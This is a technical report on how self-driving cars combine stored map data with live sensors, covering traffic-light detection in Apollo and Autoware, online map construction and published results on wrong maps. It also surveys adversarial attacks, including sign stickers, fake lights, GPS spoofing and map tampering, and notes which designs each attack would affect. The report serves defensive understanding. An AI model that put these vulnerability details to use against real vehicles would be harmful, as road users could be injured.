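# Map priors in self-driving cars and their effect on attacks with false signs, signals and lane markings

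## What a self-driving car knows before it looks

A self-driving car's sensors (cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the road as it is now. Its computers also store data that people or other cars collected earlier, such as where the lanes run, which signs stand at which junction and what speed limit applies. For most of a journey, the stored data matches what the sensors detect.

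A self-driving car approaches a junction where its map records a stop sign, but its camera software reports no sign, or a speed limit sign instead. The map may be out of date because a road crew has removed the stop sign. A parked truck may be blocking the view. Or someone may have stuck a printed pattern on the sign that looks like graffiti to a passing driver but makes the software misread it. Whatever the reason, the car has a few seconds to brake or carry on.

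### Where stored data enters the software

Engineers usually divide driving software into stages. The survey *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists four main ones: localization, perception, prediction and planning. Stored data can enter at each stage.

Localization means working out where the car is on the map. The survey *High-Definition Maps*, by Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues, puts the required precision at 10 centimeters. GPS is not reliably that precise everywhere, and Waymo (2020) says it struggles in tunnels and between skyscrapers. The software therefore compares what the lidar and cameras detect, such as curbs, lane markings and the shapes of buildings, with the same features in the map, and looks for the position where they match best. A localization error affects every later stage, because the car then looks up the wrong piece of road.

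Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, such as vehicles, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights and lane lines. The map can help by narrowing where in an image the software searches for a particular object. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. In an example from Waymo, its car nears an intersection and detects another vehicle that might cut across its path. The map shows that the other vehicle has a stop sign, so the software can respond early if that vehicle is coming too fast to stop. The sign faces a different road, so the Waymo car's sensors may not have a good view of it, and the map can supply the information they miss.

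Planning then chooses a path and a speed. It uses the map's lane geometry and traffic rules to discard impossible or illegal trajectories. At the junction described above, this stage decides whether the car stops.

The boundaries between stages vary. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a newer survey of attacks on perception, classifies localization as part of planning. Some developers train one network to do most of these jobs. In 2022, Shen and colleagues still described that approach as confined to demonstrations. But Khan and colleagues point out the assumption that each stage relies on the output of the stage before it. If perception misses the stop sign, the sign will be missing from the data that planning receives, unless some part of the software compares perception's output with the map.

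### Maps for people and maps for software

An ordinary navigation map guides a human driver, who can see the lanes and signs herself. Elghazaly and colleagues report that such maps are precise to 5 to 10 meters and describe roads but not individual lanes. The enhanced maps used for functions such as lane keeping are precise to about 50 centimeters. A high-definition map, or HD map, is precise to less than 10 centimeters in their comparison, though developers also use the name for maps accurate to decimeters. It records lanes, signs, traffic lights and the rules attached to them. Elghazaly and colleagues trace the idea to a 2010 planning workshop of Mercedes-Benz researchers in Stuttgart and note that no standard yet defines what an HD map must contain.

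Most HD maps store their contents in layers. The bottom layer is a three-dimensional model of the street, built from lidar scans or images. The geometric layer above it represents a stop sign, for example, as a point with coordinates. Only the semantic layer identifies that point as a stop sign rather than, say, a traffic light, so a map can place an object correctly but mislabel it. Other layers describe which lanes connect to which and what is currently happening on the road.

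In statistics, a prior is what one believes before new evidence arrives, and by analogy a map prior is the information a car has about a place before its sensors report. Elghazaly and colleagues describe the HD map as a "virtual sensor" with unlimited range that is unaffected by fog and darkness and would not fail if kept accurate and up to date. The comparison is useful but somewhat overstates the map's reliability, because the map, unlike a camera, provides an earlier measurement of the junction, which is reliable only to the extent that nothing has changed since.

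### Who collected the data, and when

Stored data comes from three places, and the differences turn out to matter a good deal for security.

The first is a map made in advance. Waymo's staff manually drive sensor-equipped vehicles down every street in a new area, process the scans into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signals, and test the map before any driverless car uses it. Waymo also lists stop signs among the features it maps before operating in an area.

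Other cars are a second source of prior knowledge. Elghazaly and colleagues describe a map layer, built from a fleet's experience, that records where accidents cluster, how traffic lights tend to change, and how likely a roadside parking space is to be free at a given hour. They call this the "priors" layer, using the word more narrowly than this report does. Fleets also correct the map itself. When a Waymo car detects a change in the road, it automatically uploads the data, which the rest of the fleet receives, in some cases after the company's mapping team has checked it.

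Finally, a car may remember what it detected earlier in the same trip, which requires no HD map. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study of production cars, found that several keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location.

Suppose somebody puts stickers on the stop sign tonight. A map surveyed last year still contains the sign, because the survey was done before the stickers were added. Fleet data is less secure. Cars that pass tomorrow carry the same cameras and software, so they may misread the sign in the same way, and their reports could then enter the shared record. The car's own memory is the least independent source, since it consists of what the camera software reported a moment ago. If the software misread the sign on the whole approach, the memory contains no correct reading. Unfortunately,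 the sources that are harder for a vandal to influence also tend to be older. The survey is the hardest of the three to influence and the most likely to be out of date.

### Hidden signs, false signs and altered signs

Spoofed scene content is anything a person adds to or changes in the physical scene to make driving software misperceive what is there. *TPatch* (2024), a paper on adversarial patches, distinguishes three types of attack. A hiding attack makes the software miss a real object. An appearing attack, which the paper calls a "creating" attack, makes it report an object that does not exist. An altering attack makes it mistake one object for another.

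Each form of attack makes the camera software disagree with the map in a different way, but ordinary events can cause the same disagreements. In a hiding attack, the map contains a stop sign that the software doesn't detect, which also happens when a crew removes the sign or a truck blocks it. In an altering attack, the map and the software both have a sign at the same spot but of different types, much as they would if the city had replaced the sign. In an appearing attack, the software detects a stop sign where the map has nothing, as it would if a real sign had just been installed.

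A false sign can also appear without an attacker. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a camera that detects a stop sign that is really a reflection in a storefront or part of an advertisement on the back of a bus. Lidar can help expose these because it measures shape, and a reflection has no octagonal plate behind it. It should help much less with a sticker on a genuine sign, because the plate is where it should be. The same three forms apply to traffic lights and lane markings. Khan and colleagues, for instance, say attackers may aim to make a car misinterpret road markings and drift out of its lane.

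Two other attacks target what the car expects from its map and leave the scene unchanged. GPS spoofing sends false satellite signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position, which can lead the car to look up the wrong part of an accurate map. Tampering with the map file changes the expectation directly. Researchers have studied these attacks much less. Of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed in 2022, more than 86% concerned perception and at most 6.2% localization. Half of the attacks changed the surface appearance of an object, for example with stickers or posters.

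### Why a printed pattern can mislead a neural network

A person recognizes a stop sign by features she could name, such as its red color, eight sides and four white letters. A neural network learns whatever features of labeled images help it predict the label, and ordinary training doesn't limit it to the features people use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard image collections are full of "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. A pattern printed on a stop sign can shift those features toward "speed limit" while the octagon stays plainly visible. The result is an adversarial example, an input modified so that the network misclassifies it although a person would still classify it correctly.

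Later work has looked for the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons. The features must then share neurons, so they interfere with each other, and activating one activates others (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025). Small changes to many unrelated features can then add up to a large change in the one that decides the label, which would explain why adversarial patterns often look like noise. The first paper claims only that superposition is at least one cause, and the question does not seem settled. For road signs, the cause matters less than the fact that an adversarial example made for one network often works on another trained separately, so an attacker may not need a copy of the car's software.

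Most of this research used digital images. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, final version 2018) made road signs the standard example. A pattern on a real sign has to keep working as a camera approaches and the angle and light change, and it was not obvious that any pattern would. The team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the target network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every image from their laboratory test and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

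The result is narrower than its fame suggests. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves. A classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign and only has to name it, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a view of the whole street. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. But Eykholt's team soon extended their method to a widely used detector, and Shen and colleagues count two papers from 2018 that demonstrated attacks on camera detectors in the physical world. Even so, a detector is only one component of a car, and a wrong output in single frames does not necessarily change what the car does. Later software may smooth over the error or compare the output with stored data.

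### With a driver and without one

How much an error matters also depends on how much the car relies on a human driver. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the system controls steering, speed or both, but a human must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver may look away under set conditions but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating domain, which might be a mapped city in tolerable weather, and a Level 5 car would not have that limit.

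The sign display on the dashboard of an ordinary new car is driver assistance. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition for at least 13 of the 15 leading car brands in the United States. If such a display misses a stop sign, an attentive driver still sees the sign and brakes. In a driverless taxi nobody is there to do this, so the software has to resolve any disagreement between the camera and the map. The taxi probably has much better stored data, though, since assistance functions mostly use the coarser maps or none. Evidence from one kind of car therefore transfers poorly to the other. For example, a sticker that blanks the display in a family car might not make a taxi with a surveyed map drive through the junction without stopping.

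### When the two sources disagree

Comparing sensor readings with stored data, which engineers call a cross-check, requires a rule for which to act on when the two disagree. In Waymo's own accounts, the car follows its sensors and reroutes when they detect a road closure that the map lacks, but it relies on other information instead of the camera when the camera picks up a stop sign in a shop window.

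Always trusting the map over the cameras, or the cameras over the map, can't handle both real road changes and tampering. A car that always followed the map would ignore every new sign, and the map couldn't protect a car that always followed its cameras from a tampered scene. A cautious designer might have the car stop if either source reports a stop sign. This would defeat an attack that hides a stop sign at any junction the map covers correctly, though the car would make some needless stops where crews have removed signs. It would also guarantee that a false stop sign at an unmapped spot worked. Speed limits are harder because it is unclear which error is safer. A car that suddenly slows to 25 mph on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

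## How published designs use stored maps

Whether a car can compare camera images with its map depends on what the software uses the map for. Many designs use stored data without comparing it with anything. Engineering papers, open-source code and developers' documents describe these uses, with the most detail on traffic lights.

### Finding the right traffic light

Lidar can measure the housing of a traffic light but can't detect which lamp is lit. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, note that software can read a standard light only from camera images. This is difficult because the lamps are small, brake lights and shop signs have the same colors, and a large junction may have half a dozen lights, of which only one or two apply to the car's lane. Fairfield and Urmson therefore mapped each light's three-dimensional position and what it controls in advance,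 so that the software could predict where the light would appear in the image.

*Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes the same idea in Junior, a Volkswagen Passat automated by a Stanford team. Junior was among the winners of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a robotic car race on a closed course without traffic lights. For real streets, the team gave it a list of light positions. The software began searching for a light at a distance set by the camera's resolution and the car's braking distance. It searched only the part of the image around the expected position for a shape resembling a light, and combined the results over successive frames. It determined the light's color from the hue at the best match.

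Because the regions were small, Junior could examine several lights at one junction separately and treat each as an independent reading of the same signal, so a truck blocking one light mattered less. Junior ignored the left-turn lights when it was in another lane. Levinson and colleagues credit these methods with getting their car through signal-controlled intersections in real traffic for the first time. But they give no accuracy figure for the lights, and a safety driver was always behind the wheel.

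### From a map position to a patch of pixels

The predicted position comes from ordinary camera geometry. Let P be the light's position in map coordinates, C the camera's position, and R the rotation that turns the map's axes into the camera's axes. The light's position relative to the camera is then

(X, Y, Z) = R(P − C)

where X is the distance to the right, Y the distance down and Z the distance straight ahead. The light should appear at column u and row v of the image:

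u = u₀ + f·X/Z

v = v₀ + f·Y/Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, and (u₀, v₀) is the point where the camera's axis meets the image. P comes from the map. C and R come from localization, adjusted for where the camera is mounted on the car. None of these values comes from the image, so the software can compute the search region before processing the image, but any localization error directly affects the region's position.

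If the software places the car e meters too far to one side, X changes by e and the predicted point moves by f·e/Z pixels. With a 6 mm lens and pixels 3 micrometers wide, for example, f is 2,000 pixels.

| Sideways position error | Shift for a light 100 m ahead | Shift at 50 m | Shift at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 2 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 1 m | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 80 pixels |
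| 3 m | 60 pixels | 120 pixels | 240 pixels |

A signal housing about 35 cm wide covers 7 pixels at 100 m and 28 pixels at 25 m. A sideways error of 1 m moves the prediction by almost three housing widths at any distance, because the shift and the light's image grow in proportion as the car approaches. Levinson and colleagues report that Junior estimated its sideways position to within 10 cm, which would keep the prediction within about a third of a housing width.

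Position errors along the road matter much less than sideways ones. For a traffic light 50 m ahead and 3 m to the right, a 1 m error along the road moves the light's predicted column in the image by about 2.5 pixels, compared with 40 for the same error sideways. Tang, Shen and Chen make the same point in *Fooling Perception via Location*, a study of attacks on the search region.

A one-degree error in the car's heading moves a light's predicted position in the image by about 35 pixels at any distance. A sideways position error of 1.75 m would cause the same shift for a light 100 m away, as would an error of 0.44 m at 25 m. Bumps that tilt the camera have a similar effect vertically. In Autoware, another open-source driving system, the code that projects mapped lights has parameters for vibration, according to wenyu-notes' *traffic_light_map_based_detector*, a programmer's notes on that code.

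The map can also be wrong about height. *TLD-READY* (2024), a paper on deciding which traffic lights are relevant, notes that annotations with mounting heights are particularly scarce. A 1 m error in height shifts the prediction as far vertically as a 1 m error in position shifts it sideways.

### Baidu Apollo's procedure

Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, which also uses it in robotaxis. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes how version 2.0 uses an HD map to locate traffic lights. The software repeatedly queries the map for lights ahead. For each light, the map stores an identifier and the 3D coordinates of its four corners. The software projects these corners into the images of two cameras, one with a 25 mm telephoto lens and one with a 6 mm wide-angle lens.

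Apollo uses two lenses to combine long range with a wide view. Its designers wanted a range of more than 100 m, and at that distance the housing in the example above would be 7 pixels wide through the wide lens and about 29 through the telephoto. But the telephoto's view is narrow, so the light often falls outside it on a bend or close to the junction. The software picks the longest lens whose image should contain all the mapped lights, based only on their projected positions.

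Apollo's document describes the projected position as "not completely reliable", because the calibration, localization and map label can each be inaccurate. Its example image shows a projected box well away from the real light. The software therefore draws a larger region of interest around the projection and runs a neural network inside it to find the exact outline of any lights.

The region may contain more lights than the map query returned. According to the document, Apollo then chooses among them by detection score and by the expected position and shape. Tang and colleagues, who studied the later version 5.0, describe a simpler rule in which Apollo picks the light nearest the projected box.

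The nearest-light rule can select the wrong signal head when the predicted position is off to the side. If two heads hang side by side, 3.5 m apart, and both are inside the region, an error of more than 1.75 m toward the wrong head makes it the nearer one. A smaller region could exclude the wrong head, but one that is too small would also miss the right one. *TLD-READY* lists the need for large regions among the weaknesses of Apollo's approach.

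A second network then classifies the chosen light as red, yellow, green or black. The software records black, meaning uncertain, if none of the four is probable enough. If the current reading is black or unknown but the light had a definite state for some time before, a final step reports that earlier state. This step also treats any yellow that follows red as red until green appears, since yellow should come only after green.

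If the detector finds no light in the region, the status is "unknown". The document is not entirely clear about what happens next. It says the software skips the remaining steps, but it also describes the memory step as handling unknown lights. Tang and colleagues found in simulation that the planner stops the car when the map contains a light that the detector can't find.

This design prevents some attacks but not others. A fake traffic light on a street with no mapped signal should have no effect, because the software never searches there. Covering a real light should make the car stop, which is a nuisance but usually safer than driving on. The map doesn't protect against attacks that change a real light's apparent color, because it records only where the light is. A fake light hung close to the real one would also fall inside the region the software searches, and the outcome would depend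 on how the software chooses between them.

### Detecting first and matching afterwards

Autoware's traffic-light software works much like Apollo's. According to *Traffic Light Detection*, a guide from the vehicle company PIX Moving, the software uses the map to pick out a rough region of the image. A neural network then finds a finer box within that region, the software classifies the light's color, and the planner uses the result to adjust the car's speed. *Detection*, a design document from TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, explains that the software starts with the map because one image may contain many signals, but only a few concern the car. If Autoware has a planned route, according to the programmer's notes, it checks only the lights on that route. Otherwise it checks them all.

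A system can also detect lights before it uses the map. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), a network searches the whole image, and the software then uses the map to keep the relevant lights and discard false detections. This takes more computing, but a position error can't make the detector miss the light. The error can still make the software discard the correct light afterwards. The paper proposes using the map to limit the search area as future work, because searching a smaller area would save time or allow higher-resolution images.

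*Zeus* (2020), which describes a car that twice won a student competition, also matches detections to projected lights. After a match, the software can look up in the map which lane the light controls. It keeps the last 10 detections for each expected light to smooth out errors. It also removes detected boxes that are the wrong size for a light at the distance given by the map. The housing in the earlier example should be about 14 pixels wide at 50 m, so a box 40 pixels wide probably contains something else.

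*aUToLights* (2023), a multi-camera system, matches all mapped lights to all detections at once, one to one, so the same detection can't be assigned to two mapped lights. It also allows for mistakes in the map. The software doesn't track a mapped light that the cameras don't detect, but it does track a detected light that the map lacks, estimating its distance from the standard size of a traffic light.

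Without a map, the software has to infer from the image which light applies. *TLD-READY* describes one method that picks the largest and topmost light, and another in which a network uses the positions of lights, lane lines and lane arrows. The first would pick the wrong light wherever the largest one belongs to a turning lane. Unlike Apollo's method, both work on streets that nobody has annotated.

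### Measured gains, and a yellow moon

Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015), in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, measured how much the prior helps. They recorded more than 30 km of driving in Oxford, on routes with 102 traffic lights, and labeled the lights by hand in a 3D map. Their software computed how uncertain each predicted position was, searched only the part of the image where the light was likely to be, and gave more weight to detections close to the prediction. They compared the versions' precision, the share of reported lights that were real, at a setting where the detector found 99% of the lights.

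The map prior improved precision by up to 40% over a detector with no prior. Weighting detections by their closeness to the predicted position accounted for up to 15%. Giving the software only the number of lights to expect in an image, without their positions, improved the combined precision of detection and color reading by more than 20%. The prior also cut the average processing time from 5.23 seconds per image to 0.53, because the software no longer had to search most of the image.

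Barnes and colleagues also simulated navigation equipment ranging from a £35 GPS receiver to systems costing £100,000 or more. Position uncertainty of up to 0.6 m made little difference to precision, and the weighting helped most when the position estimate was poor. So a car can benefit from a map of traffic lights without centimeter-accurate positioning, provided the software accounts for uncertainty in the car's position.

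These results are more than a decade old, and the detector was a much simpler classifier than a current neural network. A better detector makes fewer false detections, so the gain in precision would probably be smaller today. The saving in computation depends less on the detector, because it comes from searching fewer pixels. The tests also took place in daylight and used simulated position errors.

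A detector without a map can make mistakes that look absurd to a person. Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps* reports that a Tesla owner posted a video of Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, mistaking a low moon for a yellow traffic light and repeatedly commanding the car to slow down. Tesla did not publicly explain the error. Michael Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Axios that an HD map would show the car that there were no traffic lights in the area. Deva Ramanan of Argo AI, then a competitor of Tesla, said a system should combine spatial, temporal and prior knowledge to distinguish the moon from a traffic light.

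Ramsey's explanation is plausible, but it comes from an outsider, and a map is not the only remedy. The moon is about half a degree across, as wide as a 30 cm lamp seen from 33 m away. A real lamp doubles in apparent size when the car halves the distance, while the moon stays the same, so software that tracked the "light" for a few seconds could reject it without stored data. With a map like Apollo's, the software wouldn't search that patch of sky unless the moon was low behind a mapped junction. The search region would then cover the moon, and the software would have to reject it by its size, its shape or its distance from the expected position.

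### Lanes taken from the map

Planning software needs to know where the car's lane runs well beyond the next few meters. A driver-assistance system usually gets this from lane markings that its camera detects as the car drives, while driverless designs can read it from the map. Sato, Wang and colleagues say in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* that Baidu Apollo and Autoware use the lane lines in their map data without detecting any on the road. That can't be true of every version, because the camera software in Apollo 2.5 detected lane markers and grouped them into lines labeled by their position relative to the car.

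Once localization has placed the car in a mapped lane, the planner can describe every position by its distance along a center line and its sideways offset from that line. Junior's planner used these coordinates to generate many candidate paths, and it penalized those that ended further from the line or required jerky movements.

The map supplies lanes that the camera cannot see, such as those around a bend, under snow or behind a truck. But the car then depends on its position estimate. A car 1.9 m wide, centered in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If the position estimate is off by 10 cm sideways, the car drives 10 cm off center and nobody notices. If it is off by 1 m, the wheels on one side are 20 cm over the line, while the planner still computes that the car is in the middle of its lane.

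False lane markings should have little effect on a planner that takes its lanes only from the map, since no part of the software interprets them as lane lines. They can still affect how the car finds its position. Junior did this by comparing the infrared brightness of the ground with a stored map, in which lane markings stand out. For each small patch of ground, the map recorded the average brightness and how much it varied, so the software could rely most on the patches likely to stay the same. A false stripe would change only a few of the many patches, so it should disrupt this method less than it would a camera-based lane detector, although Levinson and colleagues did not test this.

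Ordinary cars rarely have HD maps to rely on. Sato and colleagues explain that these maps are expensive to make and maintain, and that the lidar normally used to locate the car on them costs too much for a family car. Popular lane-centering systems therefore steer by camera. According to the same paper, Tesla's system and OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, use maps only for navigation.

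### Rules that a car cannot see

A stored map can give a car information that isn't visible from where it is, such as the stop sign facing cross traffic in Waymo's example. In a Waymo video from San Francisco, the map already marks a street as one-way, so the car can react quickly when another vehicle comes the wrong way. The map also distinguishes real driveways from similar-looking shop fronts with roller doors and lowered curbs, which shows the software where a vehicle might emerge.

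A map can also store local traffic rules that cameras cannot detect. San Francisco has "Safety Zones" where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars. Unless signs indicate otherwise, a car may go no faster than 10 mph when passing a bus stopped near one. Waymo encodes these zones in its map. A camera might well recognize the bus, but it could not infer the speed rule from the image.

Stored rules like this can go out of date. If the city removes the cross street's stop sign, the car will still predict that vehicles there will stop, and it can correct that prediction only once an approaching vehicle is in view.

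Live sensors can sometimes check such rules. Levinson and colleagues built a lidar detector that located signs around the car with 89% precision. A second program distinguished stop signs from other signs by their outline, even from behind or from the side. The researchers suggested this could help a car tell a two-way stop from a four-way stop. Since the program works from shape, a pattern printed on the sign shouldn't affect it. Their main aim, though, was to save labor in making maps.

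### Maps made by passing cars

The maps described so far come from survey drives, which are slow and expensive. Maps can also be built with data from cars that people are already driving. The best-known example is Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance technology. When Axios wrote about the company, its camera chips were in 88 million cars. Agreements with six carmakers, including Volkswagen, BMW and Nissan, allowed many of those cars to collect and share data about their surroundings, which Mobileye used to keep updating its maps.

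In the process Elghazaly and colleagues describe, the cars gather measurements from cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors and send them to a server. The server aligns data from different cars, extracts features such as lanes and signs, and sends the finished map back to the vehicles. Consumer-grade sensors are less accurate than survey equipment, so the software that combines the data has to be more sophisticated.

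Averaging repeated passes reduces some of the error. If each car's position is off by about 3 m and the errors are independent, the average of 100 passes is off by only about 0.3 m, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the cars share. A tall building that distorts satellite signals the same way every day would leave the map wrong after any number of passes, and so would a sticker that makes every camera of one model misread the same sign.

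Data from passing cars can also show how people drive. Developers already add such knowledge by hand, and Axios mentions instructions to stay below the speed limit on a particular stretch or to stop beyond the line at a junction where the view is poor. Traces from many cars could supply similar information automatically, along with the path drivers follow where lane markings have worn away.

This kind of record is useful against altered signs because it depends on human eyesight rather than on the cameras under attack. If a stop sign had a misleading pattern on it, the cars' cameras might report a speed limit sign, but human drivers would still stop, and the traces would show every car slowing to a halt. To corrupt the record, a vandal would have to change the way many people drive. The record is less precise than a sign, however. Cars also slow down for queues, and drivers routinely exceed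 speed limits, so a trace of their speed is poor evidence of the limit.

### Where to look, what to assume, what to compare

These designs use the stored map in different ways. In Apollo's traffic-light software, the map mostly determines which part of the image the detector searches. This prevents false detections elsewhere in the image, but the camera alone determines whether the light is red. When the planner takes lane geometry or cross traffic's right of way from the map, the sensors never check that information. Paint or stickers can't change it, but the sensors can't correct it if it's wrong.

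A design has a cross-check only if it compares the map with what the sensors detect. Waymo's software compares live data with the map to find changes in the road. The system that Sato and colleagues propose measures the area between the lane center that the camera detects and the route shape in an ordinary online map, and raises an alarm when the area is too large. One car can use its map in all three ways, and in a neural network that takes the map as an input, these uses may be hard to separate.

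Published designs differ in how they handle disagreements between the map and the cameras. When the map contains a traffic light that the cameras can't find, Apollo's planner stops the car, whereas *aUToLights* treats the map as mistaken and doesn't track the light. When the cameras could see a light that the map lacks, *aUToLights* tracks it, but Apollo doesn't look for it. Covering a real light would therefore stop an Apollo car, but could keep *aUToLights* from tracking the light. A fake light at an unmapped spot might work against *aUToLights* but not Apollo. Even without an attack, an Apollo car with an outdated map could stop for a light that the city has removed or drive past a new one.

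## Learned map priors and what happens when they are wrong

In the designs described so far, engineers specify in code what the map is used for. Newer systems often give a neural network both the map and the camera images, and training determines how much the network relies on each. Others use a network to map the lanes as the car drives, instead of relying on a detailed map made in advance.

### Drawing the map while driving

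In online map construction, a neural network draws the local lane map from live sensor data. A common design uses six cameras that cover all directions around the car. An encoder converts their images into features, numbers that describe what each part of an image contains, and arranges them on a grid representing the ground from above. A second network, the decoder, turns the grid into lines. It starts with a fixed set of "queries", each a string of numbers standing for one possible road element, and adjusts them over several rounds until each describes a lane divider, a road edge, a pedestrian crossing or nothing at all. The networks discussed here don't draw signs or traffic lights, so the experiments below concern the shape of the road.

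Researchers at car companies mainly cite cost and upkeep as reasons for this approach. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese companies Ruqi Mobility and GAC Group, says the expense of making and maintaining HD maps is pushing the industry toward online construction. *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), from Nissan, adds that an HD map can mislead a car at roadworks and temporary lanes. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Mercedes-Benz, argues that online construction is necessary because the world constantly changes. These are the companies' own claims, made in papers that each propose an alternative, and none of the papers says what an HD map costs. All three teams still give their networks a stored map, though a cheaper one.

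It is harder to tell which mapping methods particular companies use in their cars. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, say that Mobileye and the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto have adopted online map construction. But they cite a Mobileye page about its crowdsourced map, a 2024 market report and a research paper, which are weak evidence about current products. Mobileye's crowdsourced map is stored data, so a company can use both stored maps and online map construction. In 2020, Waymo described surveying every street in advance, while Sato and colleagues describe Tesla's system as using maps only for navigation.

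### How stored data enters a network

One way to give a network a map is to draw it as a picture. Peng and colleagues' software retrieves the stored lines around the car's estimated position, draws them on a top-down image aligned with the camera grid, and adds this image to the camera features as extra channels. The network's later layers process map and camera data together. If localization puts the car 2 m too far to the left, every stored line is 2 m out of place relative to the camera features.

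Monninger and colleagues keep the map as vectors. Each road in their navigation map is a list of points, and a small network converts each list into a string of numbers called an embedding. The decoder combines the embeddings with the elements it is drawing through attention, an operation that lets a network look up the most relevant items in a set:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Q represents the road elements the network is drawing. K and V are two encodings of the stored roads, K for matching and V for content. Multiplying Q by K gives each stored road a score for how well it matches an element. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the encodings used for matching, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the V encodings. If three stored roads have scores of 2, 1 and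 0 after the division, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Because the weights always add to 1, this step returns some mixture of stored roads even when none fits. If three roads matched equally badly, each would get a weight of one third. Later steps can still reduce the influence of this mixture, but only if the network learned to do so in training. A separate attention step does the same lookup on the camera features. Monninger and colleagues got slightly better results by putting the map step first. They compare this order to starting from a prior and updating it with evidence.

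Some systems store data that a person couldn't read as a map. Shon and colleagues describe two, Neural Map Prior and NeMO, which save the grid features from earlier drives and update them on each new pass. In *RTMap*, Du and colleagues (2025) object that these stored features take up a lot of space and don't suit manual inspection. If a misleading road marking had affected the features, a mapping team would have trouble finding the error.

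A network can also store its own output. Peng and colleagues' software saves confident predictions in a shared store and retrieves them when the car needs predictions for the same area again. Their network scored 64.9 out of 100 with no stored data and 74.0 with its own earlier predictions. But these predictions, like remembered signs, can repeat an earlier misreading.

Satellite images are another source of map priors. *ReSMap* (2026) describes a network that combines camera and satellite features according to each branch's confidence and can fall back on the satellite image when cameras fail. The satellite branch depends on accurate positioning, and its images go out of date when a crew repaints the lanes.

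These networks learn during training how much to rely on the map and how much on the cameras, so the balance depends on the kind of maps they were trained with. No hand-written rule compares the two and decides which to follow. Peng and colleagues, for example, say they did not manually set the weighting between their network's earlier predictions and the map.

### What a wrong map does

Researchers usually test these networks on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real one is below a threshold, often 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m. The score, mean average precision (mAP), combines the share of predicted lines that are correct with the share of real lines the network finds. It is averaged over thresholds and types of map element, and a perfect score is 100.

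A network trained only with good maps can learn to copy them. Shon and colleagues gave a network an accurate HD map of streets it had not seen in training, and it scored 80.7. When they removed the map, the score fell to 38.4. The map contained the lines the network had to draw, and they compare this to "memorizing the answer key". Peng and colleagues saw a larger drop in a version they had trained only with maps, from 82.9 with a map to 16.6 without.

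Giving the network a less detailed map reduces this dependence. In Shon and colleagues' own design, the map holds only the line a car follows along each lane, so the network still has to locate the markings and edges. The network scored 44.8 with these lines and 37.8 without them.

A wrong map can be worse than no map. Monninger and colleagues gave a network road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free navigation map, and tested it on unfamiliar streets over an area of 100 by 50 m. Their best version scored 27.2, and the same design without a map scored 22.4. They tested map errors on a slightly different version, which scored 26.6 with the correct map. The score fell to 17.8 when they gave it the map of a different place in the dataset, as might happen if a car retrieved the map of a place it had already left. With a map from a random point in the area, possibly nowhere near a road, the score was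 20.1. The plausible false map therefore did more harm than the implausible one, and GPS spoofing can supply a plausible false map.

Smaller errors can also lower performance. When Shon and colleagues simulated random position errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, their network's score fell from 44.8 to 36.0, slightly below its score with no map. The errors also misplaced the network's own earlier predictions, so the map may not account for the whole loss.

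Training a network with bad maps considerably reduces the harm a wrong map does. Monninger and colleagues retrained their network with the map of another place in 10% of cases. It then scored 24.0 with a wrong map, but its score with the right one fell from 26.6 to 24.7. Peng and colleagues trained their network half the time with no stored data, 30% of the time with only its own earlier predictions, and 20% of the time with both those predictions and a distorted map. In the distorted maps, about half the lines were out of place by up to 6 m. The network scored 74.0 without a map, 80.9 with a distorted one and 85.6 with a perfect one. Shifting the whole map by up to 9 m lowered the score to 74.6, still no worse than having no map.

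| Network and stored map | No map | Correct map | Wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, lane map | 74.0 | 85.6 | 74.6 (whole map shifted by up to 9 m) |
| Shon and colleagues, HD map | 38.4 | 80.7 | not reported |
| Shon and colleagues, lines along lanes | 37.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 (position error of about 1 m) |
| Monninger and colleagues, navigation map | 22.4 | 26.6 | 17.8 (map of another place) |
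| Monninger and colleagues, trained with some wrong maps | 22.4 | 24.7 | 24.0 (map of another place) |

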